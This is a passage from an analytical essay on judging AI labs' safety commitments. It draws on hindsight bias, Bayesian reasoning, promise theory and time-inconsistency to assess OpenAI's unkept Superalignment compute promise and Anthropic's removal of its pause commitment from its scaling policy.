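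Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that the students never did the exercise. In the studies where such an exercise had worked, people had to state reasons why something else might have happened, or list the facts that supported other outcomes. Someone assessing Superalignment should write down how else things might have gone before giving a verdict. For example, OpenAI might have planned to supply most of the computing power in the fourth year and done so, or a new method might have let the team do its work with much less computing power. If the assessor can support such alternatives with evidence from 2023, the failure was less certain than it now looks.

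Using judges who don't know the outcome is a much stronger remedy. The gap between people who knew the outcome and the foresight groups, who didn't, was 33 percentage points in the flood experiment and averaged 10.8 points in Fischhoff's first experiment. A judge who really doesn't know the result should be free of this bias.

Judges who don't know the outcome are hard to find. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split negligence trials so that jurors would rule on the defendant's care before hearing about the harm. Jurors would still guess that there had been an accident, since otherwise there would be no trial. Anyone asked to assess a lab's safety plan from 2023 will similarly guess that something went wrong with it. Removing the names and mixing in plans that the labs carried out would help, although a plan to align superintelligence with a fifth of a company's computing power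 would be hard to disguise.

The remaining option is to use judgements that people recorded before the outcome, such as the 15% chance of success on the play-money market that Filan mentioned. Play money is a weak incentive, and the figure may reflect the views of only a few enthusiasts. Even so, it undermines any claim that people in 2023 generally expected the four-year goal to succeed. The market didn't cover whether OpenAI would deliver the computing power, so the figure doesn't show what people expected about that.

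### How far failure should count

A judge can still treat failure as evidence. Fischhoff accepted that people can learn from outcomes. If someone had seen four wars just like the one in Nepal and the Gurkhas had won two of them, a further Gurkha victory would be a good reason to raise the Gurkhas' estimated chance of winning above 50%.

Baron and Hershey explain that a result adds nothing to the assessment of a decision if the judge has all the information the decider had. They add that if the decider knew things the judge doesn't, a bad result makes it more likely that the decider saw bad odds and went ahead anyway. Outsiders rarely know everything a lab knew, so the failure of its plan is some evidence that the lab made a bad decision.

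Suppose that before hearing the result, a judge thinks a plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that sound plans succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 20%. Out of 100 such plans, 20 of the 50 sound ones and 40 of the 50 unsound ones would fail. Since 20 of the 60 failures would be sound plans, learning that a plan failed lowers the chance that it was sound from 50% to 33%.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

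P(sound | failed) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 33%

How strongly a failure suggests that a plan was unsound depends on how often sound plans fail. Some projects are so difficult that even a sound plan will probably fail. If sound plans succeed only 30% of the time and unsound ones 10%, failure is weak evidence that a plan was unsound.

| Kind of project | Sound plans that fail | Unsound plans that fail | Chance that a failed plan was sound |
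|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately difficult | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 20 in 60, or 33% |
| Very difficult | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 35 in 80, or 44% |

Superalignment's research goal looks more like the second row, since OpenAI called it incredibly ambitious from the start. But a company with a sound plan for supplying computing power it already had or had ordered should nearly always succeed, so a failure there would count heavily against the plan.

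Hindsight bias can enter this calculation without anyone noticing. The 50% is meant to be the judge's view before learning the result. Suppose knowing that the plan failed has lowered the judge's starting figure to 40%. Applying the rule to the first kind of project then gives 25% instead of 33%, because the judge has counted the failure twice. A checker can avoid this by having someone who doesn't know the result set the starting figure, or by using an assessment made before the result was known.

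These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true success rate of sound safety plans. The calculation is useful mainly because it requires a critic to estimate how often a good plan of this type would have failed.

### Which plans and forecasts people return to

Even someone who judges each plan fairly will get the wrong impression of a lab if they see a biased selection of its plans. Journalists are more likely to report a broken promise than a kept one. Similarly, Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

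A lab's staff might make 20 checkable promises in interviews, of which the lab keeps 16. Critics might then write about all four broken promises but only two of the kept ones. Even if every article were accurate, readers who saw only those six promises would conclude that the lab breaks two thirds of its promises, when it breaks a fifth. A lab's own publicity can mislead in the other direction by mentioning only the 16 it kept.

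The best protection is to choose the interviews before looking up any results, for instance by taking every long interview a lab's senior staff gave in a given year. The checker should then list every claim in each one, including the dull ones. A critic who instead searches Leike's transcripts for "20%" will find the promise that went wrong but may miss his nearly accurate forecast of a research paper.

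Critics' forecasts need the same treatment, because people tend to remember them generously too. In 2026, after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. He asked people to notice that he had been "right to call it empty".

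A reader on the forum LessWrong asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. The reader had searched for a source with an AI research tool and found only related remarks. In one, Yudkowsky had asked whether any company besides Anthropic would keep testing its models as they grew more capable, which someone who thought the policy empty would be unlikely to ask. The reader suspected that the prediction was made after the fact, but offered to retract if anyone could supply a link. The reader also pointed out that Yudkowsky's own essay *Hindsight bias* explains that people who know an answer greatly overestimate how obvious it was.

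Another user replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made such predictions in 2024, in a long conversation at a conference with Anthropic staff and others present. This user estimated the audience at 30 or more and thought many of them could confirm it. The reader agreed that people who were in the room should give him credit, but noted that after two years witnesses tend to remember slightly different versions.

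Testimony from several witnesses would be real evidence that Yudkowsky was sceptical in 2024, and his general pessimism is well documented. But it couldn't establish what he said would happen, how confident he was, or which of his other predictions that day turned out wrong. People can usually be believed about their own attitudes, so his claim to have distrusted the policy needs little proof, but his claim that others should therefore trust his forecasts more needs a good deal more.

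Yudkowsky also asked people to tally only how things "end up", and not to count promises that hadn't yet come due. This is reasonable up to a point, because an untested promise proves nothing. But without a deadline, every broken promise would support the prediction that labs will break their promises, and a promise kept so far would never count against it.

In a second exchange in the same discussion, one user wrote that people had told Anthropic early on that the criteria in its policy were too ambiguous. When another user asked for examples, the first admitted to having only thought it and couldn't recall a specific public comment. Someone then found an earlier recorded conversation among Anthropic's leaders. According to that user's summary, the co-founder Jared Kaplan had said in it that working out the tests and thresholds was surprisingly hard. This shows that Anthropic knew of the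 problem before giving up the commitment, but not that any critic had predicted it.

### How courts deal with hindsight

Courts have long had to judge decisions after something has gone wrong. As *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains, negligence law requires jurors to judge how reasonable the defendant's conduct was from the defendant's position at the time, not by how it turned out. That is the right standard, but the flood experiment suggests that asking people to apply it isn't enough to prevent hindsight bias. In some other areas of law, American courts go further and restrict the use of hindsight.

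One restriction is that investors who claim fraud must point to facts showing that the company's statements were misleading when it made them. In *Denny v. Barber*, a 1978 federal appeals case, a shareholder in Chase Manhattan complained that the bank's earlier reports had concealed problems with its loans. The complaint relied largely on the bank's later disclosures. The court upheld the dismissal, and Judge Henry Friendly's opinion called this kind of argument "fraud by hindsight".

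Critics of labs can apply the same rule. Evidence from July 2023 might show that Leike or the company was insincere at the time, but the later end of the Superalignment team doesn't. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a schedule for delivering the promised computing power. If that is true, the promise was weak from the beginning, and would have been even if the computing power had later arrived.

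The business judgment rule protects company directors in a similar way. Courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who can't overcome that presumption will generally lose, however badly the decision turned out. In effect, courts examine how the directors decided rather than whether the decision was wise. The equivalent test for a lab's plan would be whether the lab's leaders consulted people who understood the problem, considered the main objections and had no undisclosed interest in the decision.

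The rule doesn't transfer perfectly to AI safety plans, because it governs what directors owe to a company and its shareholders. Shareholders choose to invest, share in the profits when a risk pays off, and can spread their money over many companies. People who would be harmed by a dangerous AI system may have done none of these things, so they have less reason than a shareholder to excuse a bold decision that went wrong.

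A more general objection to such rules is that they can excuse risks that were foreseeable and that somebody pointed out at the time. Any organisation whose plan has failed can say "You only know that in hindsight", even if it ignored good advice. The majority view beforehand isn't always a safe standard either. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the chance of anything that hasn't happened yet. If so, the 24% who wanted a bridge operator before the flood may have been right, and the majority too relaxed.

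Recorded interviews are useful here because they preserve warnings as well as plans. In May 2024, Wiblin asked Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, about the worry that companies might drop their scaling policies. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two years later, and it couldn't fairly say that nobody had foreseen such a move.

But warnings are subject to hindsight too. An interviewer who spends hours asking what could go wrong will mention many risks, and some will probably happen. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the intelligence failures before Pearl Harbor, on how much easier it is to tell relevant signals from irrelevant ones after the event. A warning should therefore count for more if it was specific and reasoned, and if the critic citing it has also looked at the other warnings in the interview. The guest's reply also matters, because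 a lab that heard a precise objection and answered it badly deserves more blame than one that heard a vague worry among twenty others.

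## Telling a revised plan from an abandoned one

Labs sometimes change their safety plans because they have learned something, and sometimes because the plans have become burdensome to keep. The announcements can sound similar in both cases. A lab revises a plan when it changes the plan but keeps its aim, for reasons the original plan allowed for. It abandons a plan when it drops the aim or the binding part, whether or not it announces the change.

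Suppose a lab says that a certain university will test whether its next model can help with biological weapons. If the lab then hires a government institute instead because the university lacks the right equipment, it has revised its plan. If it drops outside testing and relies on its own staff, it has abandoned the plan, even if it calls the change an update. Many real cases are less clear. Philosophers and economists have worked on the difference for decades, mostly with examples such as theatre tickets, cigarettes and flood plains.

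### Why plans should be fairly stable

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two main reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to settle some questions early. People also need to coordinate, both with others and with their own later selves. If Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday, he can work out how to get to the airport, and his spouse can plan to meet him.

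Both benefits disappear if the planner keeps reopening the question. Bratman therefore treats leaving a plan alone as the default. Planners have to reconsider if they learn that they can't do what they intended, but normally not if they find a further reason for the plan. The difficult cases are those where a planner learns something that counts against the plan without making it impossible, such as finding out at the theatre that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering is then worthwhile only if the gain from changing the plan would outweigh the drawbacks of thinking again, including the risk of upsetting other plans that depend on this one.

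It can therefore be reasonable for people to carry out a plan they would have dropped if they had reconsidered it. Bratman contrasts this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that an intention is like an interim report, which binds no one once the view behind it turns out to be wrong. On Davidson's view, a lab could change its safety plan every month without fault. But as Bratman points out, people are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely cancels. Researchers deciding whether to join a lab's safety team have the same reason to care how easily the lab changes its plans.

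Bratman thinks a person must reconsider a plan when changing course would obviously be better, even allowing for the time and effort of reconsidering, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement. A company deciding whether to drop an expensive safety plan usually has such a reason, because it stands to gain financially from dropping it.

### Giving way to the expected pressure

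The philosopher Richard Holton explains in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* how a plan can protect people from their own later judgement. He defines a resolution as an intention meant partly to defeat contrary desires the person expects to have. Someone might resolve in the morning to work that evening, knowing they will want to do something else by then. For Holton, dropping an ordinary intention, such as a choice of restaurant, is at worst fickle, while weakness of will means unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat.

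Many safety commitments are resolutions in this sense. A lab that commits to pausing if its safeguards fall behind can expect to have a nearly finished product, impatient investors and close competitors at that point. Those pressures are poor reasons for dropping the commitment, because the lab made it in order to resist them.

Holton's example of smoking shows how a resolution can fail without anyone deciding to give it up. A smoker can sincerely want to stop soon and also reason that one more cigarette will do little harm. Since this is true of every cigarette, the smoker never stops. A lab could likewise reason that its next model is only slightly more capable than the last, so the pause can wait until after the release.

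Revising a resolution is sometimes reasonable. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and finds after a day that the thirst is far worse than expected. Carrying on would be stubborn. He adds that someone who becomes convinced a resolution rested on a false premise can drop it without weakness of will, unless that conviction is a rationalisation triggered by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat.

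That condition is hard to check, because people who rationalise are often sincere. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) describes Holton's view that temptation often leads to inappropriate shifts in judgement. A lab's leaders may honestly come to believe that a danger was overstated just when that belief becomes profitable.

A critic of a lab needs only Holton's point that some plans exist to withstand a known pressure. That point doesn't depend on whether he has captured what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will, which some philosophers dispute. The experiments in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that the ordinary concept is looser and depends on several factors.

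### What a promise adds

A person who gives up on writing a book may be weak-willed without wronging anyone. Breaking a promise is different because it involves someone else. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes two explanations of why this is wrong. Many philosophers think promising is a social practice whose rules people should follow because the practice is useful or because fairness requires it. Others think breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

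Scanlon's own theory is of the second type. Roughly, someone who deliberately leads another person to expect an action, knowing that the other person wants assurance and intending to give it, must do it unless that person consents to a change or there is some special justification. *The value of a promise* (1992) describes the theory as combining two older ones, one basing the duty on the expectations a promise creates and the other on what people do in reliance on it. A reader who believed a lab's announcement has only an expectation, while a researcher who turned down another job because of it has also relied on it and has more to lose.

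Some philosophers object that the theory is circular. A promise reassures people partly because they think the speaker is now obliged to keep it, so it is hard to see how their reassurance could create the obligation. Encarnacion, in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against one version of this objection but argues that the theory wrongly implies that some people can't make any binding promises.

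Under a simple expectation theory, a lab that nobody trusted could promise anything and owe nothing, which is an equally odd result. Yudkowsky says he never believed in Anthropic's policy, so perhaps the company didn't disappoint him, but his disbelief doesn't cancel what it owed to people who believed it.

Under either explanation, a better plan doesn't by itself release a lab from a commitment. The lab also has to deal with the people it invited to rely on the old plan.

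### When keeping a promise stops paying

A lab can break a promise without weakness of will or a change of values. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how this happens in economic policy. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but includes a later action that will no longer be the best choice when the time comes.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best choice, so they build and the government pays for the flood defences. Kydland and Prescott stress that the officials needn't be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. Each decision is the best one available in the circumstances, but the result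 is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

A lab's promise to pause can have the same structure. In this invented example, the units measure the lab's own gains and losses, not harm to others. If people believe the promise, the lab gains 20 units in recruits, customers and goodwill. Its safeguards have a one in four chance of falling behind. If they do, the lab would lose 50 units by pausing, or 10 units in reputation by breaking the promise.

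| The lab's course | Gain from being believed | Expected later cost | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promises, and would pause if necessary | 20 | ¼ × 50 = 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Promises, but would break the promise | 20 | ¼ × 10 = 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Promises, but nobody believes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the promise and meaning it leaves the lab 7.5 units better off than making no promise. But if the safeguards fall behind, the lab already has its 20 units and will lose 50 if it stops or 10 if it continues. Unless it cares enough about the danger itself, it will continue. The only thing it has learned since making the promise is that the unlucky case has arrived.

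Outsiders can make the same calculation. If they expect the lab to break its promise to pause, even a lab that would have kept it gains nothing by making it. An honest lab could therefore benefit from making the promise harder to break, for instance by signing a contract that raises the penalty for breaking it above 50.

Bratman discusses a puzzle, invented by Gregory Kavka, that resembles the lab's position. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill but not kill them. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon they have nothing to gain by drinking. Edward McClennen argues that a person with a general policy of sticking to such plans would win the money, and should therefore drink. Bratman disagrees, because in the afternoon the person will plainly see that drinking is pointless.

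If Bratman is right, intending to pause doesn't by itself give a lab enough reason to do so once pausing no longer benefits it. A promise can provide that reason. People who relied on the lab care very much whether it pauses, unlike the billionaire in Kavka's toxin puzzle, who pays for the intention to drink and has no stake in whether anyone does.

### Seven tests

Nobody wrote these accounts with AI labs in mind, but together they suggest seven questions about a changed plan.

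1. Did the lab state the ground for the change beforehand?
2. Is the new information really new?
3. Did the lab announce the change before the obligation fell due?
4. Does the new plan keep the aim?
5. Does the replacement still cost the lab something?
6. Did the lab tell the people who relied on the plan, and answer them?
7. Who made the decision, and what did they stand to gain?

A lab that said in advance what would change its mind is harder to accuse of giving way to pressure, because it named the reason before it needed one. A commitment can state such conditions in an escape clause, which says when the lab may set the commitment aside. If the clause is so broad that the lab may change course whenever "circumstances require", nothing the lab does could break the commitment. But nobody can list every good reason in advance, so a lab may have a sound reason that it didn't foresee.

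Checking whether information is new means comparing it with what the lab knew when it made the plan. Interviews are especially useful for this. If a host asked what would happen if competitors kept going, and the guest said the lab would pause anyway, the lab can't later present competition as a discovery. But a risk known in general terms can still turn out much larger than anyone expected, like the thirst in Holton's example. Hindsight bias also makes old possibilities look more obvious than they were, so a critic should find the passage where someone raised the point. Some of the lab's evidence may also be confidential.

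An early announcement gives people time to object or make other arrangements. It also means the lab decided under less temptation. In the numerical example, a lab that doesn't yet know whether its safeguards will fall behind expects to lose 12.5 units by keeping its promise. Once they have fallen behind, it loses 50. But labs can see an obligation coming before outsiders do, which weakens this test. A lab that changes its policy a month before publishing its test results may already have had early results when it decided. And a lab that gives early notice that it will break a promise still breaks it.

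Keeping the aim while changing the means is normal. Bratman observes that a person who intends to hit a target will change how they try to hit it if they learn that it is somewhere else. But a lab can describe its aim so broadly that no change counts as dropping it, since "making AI safe" could survive the loss of any particular safeguard. It is better to judge changes against the most specific aim the speaker gave at the time. If the plan was a commitment, keeping the aim isn't enough, because people may have relied on the promised action itself.

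A reader can judge how much the replacement still demands of the lab by comparing how the two versions would handle the same bad case. If the old policy would have stopped the release of a dangerous model and the new one only requires a report about it, the lab has given up most of what made the promise useful, which was that it could keep the lab from doing whatever suited it at the time. The amount a lab spends on a policy is a poor measure of safety, though, because a new technique might protect people just as well for less money, and a lab could spend a great deal on reports that protect nobody.

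Those who relied on a plan might include staff who joined because of it, officials who held off on regulating, and another lab that made a matching commitment. They deserve to hear about the change from the lab, with reasons and a reply to their objections. But the public can't release a lab from a promise the way a single person can, and the lab can choose to answer only the critics it finds easiest to answer. Even if it replies courteously to everyone, its reason for the change may still be bad.

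Whether the person who changed the plan stood to gain matters because that is the special reason for distrust that Bratman mentions. If the executive in charge of a launch decided alone to loosen the rule delaying it, outsiders should want stronger evidence than if people with no stake in the launch had agreed to the change. But people with a stake can still be right, and most people who understand a lab's models work for the lab. Independent directors may depend on management for information, and critics can have interests of their own, such as a rival company or a reputation for having predicted failure.

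How much a bad answer matters depends on whether the lab announced an intention or made a commitment. If it announced only an intention, the main concerns are whether it had a good new reason for the change and whether it kept the aim. If it made a commitment, three other questions matter much more: when it gave notice, what it put in place of the old promise, and how it treated those who relied on it.

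### How audiences judge reversals

Political scientists have studied how people react when leaders go back on their word. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to measure how the public judges its own leader for threatening another country and then backing down. Respondents disapproved across a wide range of conditions. Their disapproval grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens. According to Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), 72% of Tomz's respondents attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another.

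A penalty may still be too small to change behavior. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Trager and Vavreck point out that Tomz didn't compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. The lab in the numerical example faced a penalty for breaking its promise, but its loss from pausing would have been five times as large.

Levy and colleagues report that Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found people punished a president less for a reversal if the president cited new information. Levy and colleagues then ran a similar test with 2,226 people in six groups, all of whom read that one country had invaded another. In some versions the president threatened to send troops and then didn't, and in others the president promised to stay out and then sent them.

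Both reversals reduced support for the president, but dropping the threat reduced it more. Citing new information lessened the penalty in both cases. It helped more when the president had dropped a threat, and participants then rewarded the change of course. A lab that breaks a pause commitment is perhaps more like the president who promised to stay out, since it did something it had said it would not do. If so, citing new information might help it less. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because an imaginary war is very different from a company's safety policy.

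Levy and colleagues assigned the explanations to participants at random, so the difference in approval measures the effect of hearing an explanation, whether or not it was true. Gooch (2022) notes in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and Backfire* that politicians can offset the penalty for changing position by giving persuasive justifications. A lab with a bad reason for changing its plan therefore has as much incentive to cite new evidence as a lab with a good one.

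Suppose half of all changes to safety plans have good reasons, and labs cite new information for all of those changes and for 80% of the rest. Out of 100 changes, labs would cite new information for 90, and 50 of those would have good reasons. Hearing a lab cite new information should therefore raise an outsider's confidence that the change had a good reason only from 50% to about 56%.

Evidence that outsiders can check is much more informative. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 100 labs that changed their plans had a good reason. If all 50 published such evidence, but only 20% of the others could, then 50 of the 60 labs that published it would have a good reason, or 83%. A lab with a good reason may have to keep some of its evidence secret, but it could still show that evidence to an outside expert who is free to say publicly whether it supports the change.

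### Weakening a policy as it begins to apply

The timing of a change is most suspicious when a lab loosens a rule shortly before one of its models would trigger it. Labs publish voluntary safety policies partly so that outsiders can comment and press for improvements while there is still time. A last-minute change removes that opportunity. It also comes when the lab has the most to gain from a lower standard, and perhaps after early tests have shown that it would fail the higher one. Even if the change is right, outsiders can't easily tell it from one that is merely convenient.

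The reply is that a lab should correct a commitment as soon as it sees that the commitment is bad. People who write a policy years ahead know little about the systems it will cover. As those systems get closer, even an unbiased lab will sometimes find that a threshold was too strict or measured the wrong thing. Suppose a lab promised to hold back any model that could answer a certain set of biology questions, then discovered that all the answers were in an ordinary school textbook. Holding back a model for answering them would protect nobody. Bratman quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's phrase "superstitious rule-worship" for keeping to a rule in a case where it plainly does no good.

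The reply is right about bad commitments, but that is a reason to correct them early. A lab that saw the problem in January and said nothing until the model was ready in June can't use the problem to excuse the delay. If the lab really did discover the problem late, it can usually publish its evidence, invite objections and keep to the old rule for a short, fixed period while people respond.

Kydland and Prescott similarly want economic policy rules to be simple enough that anyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that new rules take effect only after two years. That would be too long for AI, where a lab may release several models in the meantime, but a notice period of some weeks would be practical. If the change turned out to be justified, the wait would have delayed a useful model, which is a real drawback,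 though the lab can usually recover from it. The emergency exception should cover cases where following the old rule would be dangerous, and a lab need not wait to make its policy stricter.

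## Two plans put to the tests: Superalignment and Anthropic's commitment to pause

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team without saying whether it still stood by its promise of computing power. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment openly, in a new version of its policy, and its staff publicly defended the change. The tests therefore support firmer conclusions about Anthropic, though OpenAI's conduct looks worse on the available evidence.

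### The end of the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike resigned at about the same time and explained why on X three days later. He wrote that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The press reported that day that the team no longer existed. OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply into its wider research.

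Kahn's report in Fortune followed within days. Kahn's sources said that the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, but there were half a dozen of them, and their account fits what Leike wrote under his own name. Leike's posts are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promise, because a team that had received its full share could also struggle for computing power if its experiments needed more.

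OpenAI's public replies did not settle the question. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer statement on safety. Neither reply gave a figure for the computing power that Leike's team or any other spent on aligning superintelligence, though such a figure could have refuted the reports. Companies often keep these figures secret for commercial reasons, so the omission is only modest evidence that the reports were right.

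OpenAI's best defence is that, without a schedule, most of the computing power might not have been due until the fourth year. But OpenAI would then have had to plan a large increase for a project whose team it had just disbanded, and it never said it had such a plan.

### What became of the research

Efforts to automate alignment research continued after the team ended. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024 and said his new group would work on it there. OpenAI kept a broader version of the goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

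As OpenAI describes it, the intern falls well short of the automated alignment researcher that Leike had hoped would be mostly finished by mid-2026, but that milestone was tentative, so missing it breaks no promise. The new target also covers AI research in general rather than only alignment. A system that speeds up work on more powerful models as much as it speeds up alignment could leave the original problem no closer to a solution.

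The mid-2027 deadline for solving the alignment of superintelligence has not passed, so it is too early to say the goal was missed. If Anthropic solved the problem first, Leike's forecast that some version of the plan would work might come true, but that would not count as OpenAI carrying out its part of the plan.

### Superalignment and the seven tests

Disbanding the team should be judged separately from withholding the computing power, because the computing power was a commitment and the team was a means to an end. A lab can reorganise its researchers if it has a reason. OpenAI's stated reason was "integration", which explains little when both leaders of the team have just left. The table shows the results of applying the tests to the computing power commitment, assuming that Kahn's sources were right.

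| Test | Verdict | Grounds, and where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI state the ground for the change beforehand? | No | It warned that its research priorities would evolve but put no condition on the computing power. |
| Was the information new? | No sign of it | OpenAI cited no discovery. ChatGPT was seven months old when OpenAI made the promise, so competing demand for chips was easy to foresee. |
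| Did it announce the change in time? | No | It announced no change to the promise at all. Without a schedule, though, nobody outside can say when any part fell due. |
| Did it keep the aim? | Unclear | OpenAI said the work would go on elsewhere in the company. How much of that work concerned superintelligence is unknown. |
| Did the replacement still cost it something? | Probably not much | Altman promised more work on safety but no amount. |
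| Did it tell and answer those who relied on the promise? | Not adequately | Leike had argued with the company's leaders, so they knew of his objections. The public got no explanation of the 20%. |
| Who decided, and what did they stand to gain? | Reason for distrust | According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders refused the requests. They could use the same chips for products. Their reasons are not on record. |

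On this evidence, OpenAI abandoned the binding part of the plan. The verdict would change if OpenAI showed that other teams had used the missing share to work on aligning superintelligence, because OpenAI promised that share for work on the problem, not just for Leike's team.

### What Nick Joseph said about pausing

Wiblin recorded his interview with Nick Joseph on 30 May 2024, about two weeks after the Superalignment team ended, and published it that August. Joseph described a policy built on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic modelled on the numbered safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For each level, Anthropic would name abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a weapon that could kill many people, that a model must not have without certain safeguards. It would also test for weaker abilities, to get a warning well before a model reached the dangerous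 ones. Claude 3, then its newest model, was at ASL-2.

If a model set off a warning, Anthropic might find that the test was poor and ask its board to approve a better one, or it might switch on stronger safeguards. If it had no adequate safeguards, Joseph said, it should stop training the models or hold them back from release.

Wiblin then described a problem that became central two years later. At the higher levels, Anthropic would have to protect its models from the best state-backed hackers, and nobody knew how to do that. Anthropic would then have to choose between pausing for a long time and weakening its policy, and Wiblin expected strong pressure to weaken it. Joseph answered that "we should pause" and put every effort into safety and security. If that failed, he said, Anthropic should make the case to governments and other companies that the danger was imminent.

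Wiblin pressed Joseph on what would happen if Anthropic paused for months or years while less careful rivals carried on. Joseph called this "just a risk", like the other ways a company can fail, and hoped that by then the danger would be plain enough to move governments. He said "should", so he was giving a personal opinion about what Anthropic ought to do and adding nothing to its written promise. But his answer shows that a senior manager had considered a long, costly pause that Anthropic would make alone, and thought the policy called for it.

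Joseph also said he thought the policy would be hard to break. The board had passed it, and he and his team would refuse if told to train a model in violation of it. These safeguards offer much less protection against changing the policy than against ignoring it, since staff who are loyal to the rules will follow new ones once the board approves them. Joseph's example of when a change would be proper was a test that proved too easy and didn't indicate real danger.

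He also said people should trust Anthropic less if it changed the policy in a way that "everyone thought was silly and really added risks". This standard is generous to the company, because a change that divided informed people would still meet it.

### The text and its escape clause

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment published by the research group GovAI, describes how the exceptions to this commitment changed. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2, it was enough that a rival had passed, or was about to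 pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act.

Version 2 came out after Joseph's interview. Wiblin had asked him about a clause that would let Anthropic go ahead if a competitor without a serious policy was outpacing it. That clause was broader than the emergency exception in force at the time. Joseph didn't correct him, but said the clause was a last resort and no "get-out-of-jail-free card" for a company that was falling behind commercially. Anyone relying on the recording alone would think the exception was broader than it was.

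The version history below draws on Anthropic's own list of updates as well as on Williams and Freund.

| Version | In force from | Main change that bears on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commitment to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Exception widened to cover rivals without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Threshold for AI that does AI research split into two levels |
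| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised |
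| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Still no unilateral commitment to pause |

Version 2.2 is a small example of a lab loosening a rule just before it applies. Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but outsiders had about a week to object before the release.

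Anthropic had also dropped a condition for pausing by then. In 2023, it had committed to defining ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, before it trained an ASL-3 model. Wiblin pointed out to Joseph that Anthropic would have to pause if it hadn't finished in time. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had published the capability thresholds but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson said the 2024 revision had replaced the old requirement. The revised text supports this, which shows that a company can avoid breaking a promise by amending it first.

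In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved stronger measures to the second, including security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and promised a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. Version 3.1 spelled out that Anthropic is free to pause, as every company already is.

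### The case for dropping the commitment

Anthropic's main argument is about competition. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He denied that Anthropic was making any kind of U-turn.

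The denial is hard to accept as a description of the pause terms, since Anthropic had committed to pausing and no longer has that commitment. It is more defensible as a description of conduct, because Anthropic had never had to pause under the policy and it kept the safeguards already in place.

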